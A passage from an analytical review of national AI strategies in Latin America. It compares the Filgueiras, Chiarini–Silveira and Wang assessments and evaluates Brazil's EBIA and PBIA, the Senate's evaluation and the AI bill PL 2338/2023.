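| Country | Technical | Ethical | Regulatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Absent | Values and good practice for developers | Absent |
| Brazil | Shared public data, research finance, training | Principles and training in good practice | Plans for instruments based on OECD models |
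| Chile | Research finance, shared public infrastructure | Principles that address gender inequality and effects on work | Consumer protection, privacy, cybersecurity, risk assessment |
| Colombia | Research finance through partnerships | National ethical framework | No clear mechanisms |
| Dominican Republic | Data storage and processing for the Caribbean | Principles based on human rights | Absent |
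| Mexico | Absent | Principles in line with the OECD's | Subcommittee and public consultation, but no AI-specific rules |
| Peru | Digital infrastructure and open data | Absent | Absent |
| Uruguay | Standards for reliable systems | Principles in line with the OECD's | Transparency and accountability for government AI |

The classification supports his main point that ethics is more common than regulation. He argues that governments in the region tend to confuse the two, treating a code of professional ethics as if it could control companies. Chile is the clearest exception.

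Some of the details are less reliable. Filgueiras writes that all eight strategies define ethical principles and aim to provide digital infrastructure, but his table marks the ethical level as absent in Peru and the technical level as absent in Argentina and Mexico. The entries for Argentina are especially doubtful, because Chiarini and Silveira list data, supercomputing, and "regulation and ethics" among the themes of that country's plan. Filgueiras may have meant that the plan lacked adequate instruments for these themes, but a plan can include a theme without having adequate instruments for it.

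### What governments with limited capacity can do

Filgueiras thinks that governments with limited capacity can still act. Several in the region have built public service platforms and digital payment systems such as Pix in Brazil. Brazilian public bodies have also developed AI for their own work, including Alice and Mônica at the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, and Victor at the Supreme Court. According to Filgueiras, these bodies used public data and did not work with private companies. These examples complicate his emphasis on strategies, since agencies can build useful systems even where the national strategy is poor.

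Governments have more trouble when they need a foreign company's platform. About 30% of pregnant women in Argentina miss prenatal check-ups, so the government worked with Meta on a Facebook Messenger assistant that sent reminders and information for each week of pregnancy. Filgueiras found no reports on its impact, no risk analysis and no clear protection for the women's data. The government offered the service but apparently could not supervise it. Filgueiras sees the same danger in copying other countries' regulation, because a government may adopt rules it cannot enforce.

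Filgueiras proposes investing in data infrastructure, training people who manage data as well as those who build AI, and adopting regulation that speeds up development while limiting harm. All three require the money and expertise that he says the region lacks. In *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank warns that pursuing AI sovereignty is expensive and not always effective. In *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, the Inter-American Development Bank describes a "trilemma" between protecting rights, fostering innovation and maintaining sovereignty. It proposes proportionate regulation, which is probably a more realistic goal for a small state than building its own infrastructure.

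Filgueiras also claims that the region's strategies partly break with colonial patterns, but he develops this idea much less than his argument about dependence. His best evidence is the public digital infrastructure in Brazil and Chile, and by the end of the article he argues that the way governments adopt AI is reinforcing data colonialism.

### Comparisons with South Korea and Singapore

In a study published by Ipea, Brazil's federal economic research institute, Chiarini and Silveira compared the AI strategies of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia with South Korea's. They asked whether each government had based its strategy on a study of the problem, stated the problem, supported it with data and indicators, and described the changes it expected. They rated each answer as consistent, moderately consistent, weakly consistent or absent.

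The largest differences were in data and indicators. South Korea was the only country rated consistent, because it supported each of its nine objectives with data and set targets for 2022 and 2030. For example, it planned to increase the number of AI professionals it trained each year from 300 to 4,000 and then 8,000. Colombia was rated moderately consistent, and the other three weakly consistent. None of the four South American governments tied its indicators to targets.

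This supports Filgueiras's complaint that strategies in the region set goals without adequate means of reaching them. Chiarini and Silveira also found evidence of imitation in Brazil's strategy, which copies without acknowledgement a passage from a 2016 South Korean plan about data and knowledge taking precedence over labour and capital. But they trace the weaknesses to poor diagnosis, not to dependence or political regime. Brazil and South Korea are both democracies, so the contrast between them suggests that administrative capacity matters within the same broad type of regime.

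The five countries' ratings are a limited test of state capacity. All five received the top rating on two of the four questions, and South Korea lost marks on another for presenting AI's benefits without its risks. A government could also write a well-supported strategy but fail to carry it out.

Wang examines the institutions and programmes that governments have created, as well as the documents. He divides state capacity into four kinds and rates the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore on each.

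| Capacity | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive: raising money, data and other resources | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Coercive: directing companies and agencies by non-market means | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Delivery: coordinating those involved and providing research networks and education | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
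| Informational: gathering and analysing data for decisions | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Brazil has the lowest ratings overall, as Filgueiras's account would suggest. But the ratings do not follow political regime, since Singapore, which is less democratic than Brazil, rates higher, and so do the United States and France. Wang's assessment of Brazil's 2021 strategy relies on Filgueiras's article with Junquilho, so it is not independent support for his account.

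Wang and Filgueiras also disagree about why Brazil lags. Filgueiras attributes it to dependence on foreign technology, which limits what the state can do. Wang argues that political leaders build state capacity when they feel threatened by foreign competition, and that Brazil, with no serious regional or global rival, has had little reason to hurry. On Wang's account, stronger competition should lead Brazil to invest more in its own capacity, whereas on Filgueiras's it could push Brazil into more partnerships with foreign companies.

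Wang's four cases cannot settle the question. He chose countries that had all strengthened their capacity, so he has no case in which a government felt threatened and failed to respond. He also counts recent promises when rating capacity. He rates Brazil's informational capacity "strong" largely because of an AI observatory and a centre for algorithmic transparency that the government included in its 2024 plan, but he offers little evidence that either has improved the government's decisions.

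## Where does Brazil's AI strategy fit, and why did Filgueiras judge it a failure?

Brazil's 2021 strategy, the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA), presents AI mainly as a way to make the economy more competitive, with ethical principles added. Filgueiras and Junquilho judge it a failure because the government listed goals without deciding how to reach them or winning over the people who would have to do the work. The official text supports most of their criticism that the strategy lacks the means to reach its goals. Their account of who took part is incomplete, and they offer little evidence that populism caused the failure.

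### How the ministry made the strategy

The science ministry (MCTI) issued the EBIA on 6 April 2021 and replaced its text that July. In the July version, the ministry describes how it prepared the strategy (MCTI, 2021). In 2019 it hired an AI consultancy through a cooperation project with UNESCO. It also compared policies in Brazil and abroad, and ran an online public consultation from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020. The ministry writes that the roughly 1,000 contributions served as a basis for the strategy. Filgueiras and Junquilho write at one point that the consultation opened in 2018, which appears to be a mistake.

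The strategy has six objectives:

- help to write ethical principles for developing and using AI responsibly
- secure steady funding for AI research and development
- clear away obstacles to innovation
- train professionals to work with AI
- support the development of Brazilian AI internationally
- get public bodies, companies and research centres to work together

The ministry sorts 73 "strategic actions" into nine axes. Three apply to all areas of policy, and the other six, which it calls vertical, deal with particular fields.

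| Axis | Type | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation, regulation and ethical use | Cross-cutting | 12 | Map legal barriers to AI development |
| AI governance | Cross-cutting | 15 | Create a national AI observatory |
| International aspects | Cross-cutting | 4 | Encourage exports of Brazilian AI systems |
| Qualifications for a digital future | Vertical | 9 | Set up technology training for teachers |
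| Workforce and training | Vertical | 6 | Encourage specialists to stay in Brazil |
| Research, innovation and entrepreneurship | Vertical | 7 | Define priority areas for investment |
| Productive sectors | Vertical | 4 | Build networks between start-ups and smaller companies |
| Public sector | Vertical | 10 | Use AI in at least 12 federal services by 2022 |
| Public security | Vertical | 6 | Draft a data protection law for public security |

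The target of 12 federal services is the only action with a number and a deadline, and the ministry took it from an existing digital government strategy. Filgueiras and Junquilho do not report whether the government met the target, and neither does the Senate's later evaluation.

The ministry's diagnosis focuses mainly on competitiveness. It notes that Brazil ranked 66th in a global innovation index and 80th of 132 countries in a talent index, and that the country spent 1.27% of GDP on research and development, compared with an OECD average of 2.39%. On ethics, the ministry adopted five principles from the OECD. On regulation, it wants more study of AI's effects in each sector and warns against rules that might limit innovation unnecessarily. This emphasis is consistent with Brazil's place in Antoine and Chalmers's growth-oriented group, although they may have scored a later document.

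### The argument of Filgueiras and Junquilho

Filgueiras and Junquilho first describe the policies and institutions Brazil had before its AI strategy. Two 1991 laws gave tax incentives to companies that invested in digital research, and revisions in 2018 and 2019 extended the incentives to AI. Two state companies, SERPRO and Dataprev, had processed government data for decades. The government also funded AI research centres and had an open data policy. A 2014 law, the Civil Rights Framework for the Internet, gave companies, researchers and civil society a role in governing the internet, and the government had consulted widely while writing it.

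They fault these policies for being uncoordinated. They describe Brazilian technology policy as corporatist, meaning that the state works closely with established business associations. Companies inside this arrangement collect tax incentives without having to deliver much in return, and newcomers find it hard to enter. The longer the arrangement lasts, the more reason its members have to defend it. A national strategy could have changed this by tying the separate policies to common goals.

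Filgueiras and Junquilho argue that the EBIA instead left everything as it was. The ministry did not assess how earlier policies had worked. It named no instruments, made no agency responsible for particular actions, and set up no system to monitor them. Many actions concern schools, jobs or policing, but the ministry created no mechanism to coordinate with the ministries in charge of these fields. Filgueiras and Junquilho write that without one, the actions sound like "objectives thrown to the wind".

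They find the process equally poor. By their account, the ministry treated the strategy as technical work to carry out with UNESCO and did not involve industry, universities or civil society in defining the problems. It held a consultation but neither organised the suggestions nor published the results, so nobody could tell which ones it had accepted. In their view, a strategy works only if others act on it, but companies and researchers who had no part in the EBIA kept looking for their own solutions.

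Filgueiras and Junquilho blame a combination of populism and technocracy. They argue that Bolsonaro's government distrusted coalitions and that the ministry's officials disliked dealing with society. They call the result non-design, a term from the policy scholars Michael Howlett and Ishani Mukherjee for policymaking driven by ideology or intuition, without matching instruments to goals or learning from earlier policy. The EBIA's ideology, they say, is a set of ready-made international ideas, such as "digital transformation" and the need for an ethical framework, which the ministry adopted without working out what to do with them.

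### The education axis

In education, for example, the ministry noted that only 15% of Brazilian graduates came from the exact sciences, compared with about 40% in China, and expected a shortage of qualified workers to affect 500,000 jobs within five years. It proposed to assess whether the national school curriculum needed more computing, create a digital literacy programme for every level of education, and train teachers.

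The curriculum proposal commits the government only to considering a change. The other two proposals would require money and the cooperation of the Education Ministry and the state and municipal governments that run most public schools. The ministry gave none of them a task, a budget or a date.

It did try to fill the gap after publication. The *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), a monitoring report by the Comitê de Governança da EBIA, covers events up to December 2021. The ministry had set up this committee to oversee the strategy. Brasscom, an association of technology companies, led the work on education. Its group met five times in August and September 2021 and proposed workshops, prizes for teachers and hackathons. It also suggested indicators, such as the number of schools offering advanced technology courses, but gave no starting values or targets.

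The Education Ministry is not among the group's listed participants. According to the committee, the ministry was preparing its own course to introduce teachers to AI. Brazil therefore had a relevant policy and a group planning for the same need, but the ministry that could reach the schools was apparently working separately. This resembles the fragmentation that Filgueiras and Junquilho describe.

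### What the criticism gets right and wrong

Some of their statements about the text are too strong. They write that MCTI never states in the EBIA which instruments the government will use, but it mentions research funding, ethical criteria for public procurement and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. They complain that the governance axis leaves out the data protection authority, but in that chapter the ministry expects the authority to write guidelines for data protection impact reports. The ministry also lists many of the earlier programmes they say it ignored. But it doesn't evaluate those programmes, choose between them or explain how they should work together.

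The ministry also does not reduce every problem to Brazil's place in a ranking, although they claim it does. Its chapter on public security describes a study of 151 people whom police in four states arrested in 2019 with the help of facial recognition. Of the 42 whose race or colour was known, 90.5% were black. The ministry proposes supervision, prior impact reports and a way for people under surveillance to challenge it. The diagnosis is specific, but the proposals are weak because the ministry does not decide who will supervise the police.

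Filgueiras and Junquilho do not discuss the governance committee, which first met on 7 May 2021, a month after the ministry issued the strategy. By July it had created a subcommittee for each of the nine axes. Transparência Brasil, which campaigns for open government, led the subcommittee on public security, with the Justice Ministry as deputy. The claim that the strategy lacked any monitoring or outside participation therefore fairly describes the document, but not the ministry's later work.

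But the committee's membership partly supports their broader argument. ABES, an association of software companies, led the group on regulation and ethics, which included Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Facebook. Assespro, another technology business association, led the group on international affairs. Many of the people the ministry found to work on the strategy came from the organised industry that Filgueiras and Junquilho thought was already too influential.

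The ministry wrote that others could later break the EBIA's objectives down into more specific actions, and called the strategy a living document that needed constant review. It could therefore reply that a strategy only has to set a direction, which is a reasonable defence of a vague text if the details follow soon. But the research subcommittee's *Relatório de Atividades* (2023) shows that work on defining priority areas for investment was still under way in September 2023, more than two years after the strategy was published.

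Filgueiras and Junquilho also base their verdict of failure on the strategy's design. They do not measure whether AI research, training or use in Brazil changed after 2021, and the patent data in the G20 study end before the strategy appeared. They write that policy communities saw the EBIA as a managerial requirement, but report no interviews or survey to support this. The committee's early monitoring provides little evidence of results either. It counted 17,800 Brazilian AI publications between 2013 and 2022, but put the peak year at just over 1,400, and ten years at that level would yield only about 14,000. The committee described the data as incomplete and the exercise as a trial of methods.

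Populism is the least convincing part of Filgueiras's explanation. In the EBIA, the ministry encourages diversity of gender, race and sexual orientation in AI teams and cites evidence of racial bias in policing, neither of which sounds like Bolsonaro's politics. His government may have neglected the strategy, but it did not obviously write its ideology into it. Vague commitments were also common elsewhere. Radu found that governments publishing strategies between 2017 and 2019 tended to leave obligations and enforcement deliberately ambiguous, according to *Digital Sovereignty and AI Governance*. "Weak design" would fit the evidence better than "non-design", which is probably too strong a term for a process that included a commissioned study, international comparison and a consultation.

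### What the later plan repairs

The government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who succeeded Bolsonaro in 2023, added a second document, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), covering 2024 to 2028. Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation for the Senate's science committee, treats the EBIA and the PBIA as the strategic and operational parts of a single policy. On this view, it makes little sense to condemn the EBIA for lacking what the PBIA was meant to supply, though Filgueiras and Junquilho could not have taken the PBIA into account because the government produced it three years after the EBIA.

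The clearest improvement is in funding, with the PBIA providing for about 23 billion reais of investment in five areas: infrastructure and AI development, training, public services, business innovation, and support for regulation and governance. The plan's presentation, *IA para o Bem de Todos*, puts American public spending on AI research at 63 billion reais from 2021 to 2024, but the two totals are not comparable because the PBIA's includes public and private loans and contributions from companies. According to another set of slides, *Plano Brasileiro de IA*, only 2.9 billion reais was to come from the annual federal budget, excluding grants from the national science fund, and the government has to confirm that amount each year.

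The PBIA also involves more of the government. MCTI's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, a presentation shown to the Chamber of Deputies in August 2025, describes a working group of 15 bodies that monitors the plan, proposes changes and must report on progress every year. Its members include the Education and Justice ministries, the national development bank and the main research funding agencies. Their inclusion fixes one of the faults in the education axis. The Labour Ministry and the data protection authority are still missing. The group also has no civil society groups or business associations, whereas the earlier committee had many outside organisations but few ministries.

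*Digital Sovereignty and AI Governance*, by Darci de Borba Santos Júnior of Ipea, raises a further doubt about whether the plan's instruments match its goals. He distinguishes the sovereignty a government declares from the instruments it uses to pursue it. The PBIA mentions sovereignty in all its areas but relies on subsidised credit to achieve it, while the American AI Action Plan uses deregulation, faster permits, export controls and exports of complete AI systems. Credit can help Brazilian companies buy equipment or develop products, but it does not ensure that they depend less on foreign suppliers, since a company could spend its loan on imported chips.

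Santos Júnior also calculates that the plan gives governance 0.45% of its funds, about R$100 million. That is a small sum for supervising AI across the whole federal government, and it suggests that production still comes well ahead of control. The low share is not necessarily a fault, though, since writing rules costs far less than building a supercomputer. Like Filgueiras and Junquilho, he studies the policy's design, not how the government carries it out.

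### The Senate's verdict and the AI bill

The Senate evaluation applies nine criteria to the two documents together, drawing on their texts and on public hearings in 2025. It rates eight criteria as partly met, including planning, monitoring, participation, budgeting and coordination. It rates the ninth, risk management and internal control, as insufficient because the government has no systematic method for handling risks and no contingency plans for serious failures.

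Several of Senado Federal's criticisms repeat those of 2023. It finds no formal division of responsibilities, no agreed set of indicators with starting values, no public record connecting spending to results, and no documented explanation of why the government chose some instruments over others. It also reports that both documents lack quantified targets with clear deadlines, but this overlooks the EBIA's target of 12 federal services and may be too sweeping about the PBIA as well. Its recommendations include a public dashboard of indicators, multi-year funding for the AI research centres, and a permanent body to coordinate ministries.

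Senator Marcos Pontes, the evaluation's rapporteur, had signed the EBIA as science minister. This might explain why the report calls the strategy an important milestone, but it also makes the criticisms more credible, since he had little to gain from finding fault with his own work. The report is less convincing when it calls the research centres one of the strategy's most tangible results, because it also says they had been operating since 2020, the year before the strategy came out.

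Many of the faults survived a change of government, which counts against populism as the main explanation. Lula's government brought in more ministries and far more money, but by the Senate's account it still had not settled who was responsible for what. Limited administrative capacity would explain this better, and the Ipea comparison with South Korea also suggests it. The Senate report describes Brazil as strong in AI research but short of civil servants who can manage data, audit algorithms or supervise the technology.

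The EBIA is also legally weak because it rests on a ministerial order, which a later minister can replace as easily as Pontes replaced its first text. Bill PL 2338/2023 would put AI regulation into law. It sorts systems by risk and would require those responsible for high-risk systems to document how the systems work, record failures and allow human intervention. The data protection authority, which has since become a regulatory agency, would have an important role in enforcing it. The bill goes well beyond the EBIA, in which the ministry favoured further study and voluntary standards.

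In their 2023 article, Filgueiras and Junquilho criticised the EBIA for disregarding the legislation under discussion, and expected Congress to vote soon on an AI bill. PL 2338 came two years after the EBIA, but an earlier bill, PL 21/2020, was already before Congress when the ministry published the strategy. The Senate passed PL 2338 in December 2024. A year later, when Pontes's report called its approval urgent, the Chamber of Deputies had still not voted on it.
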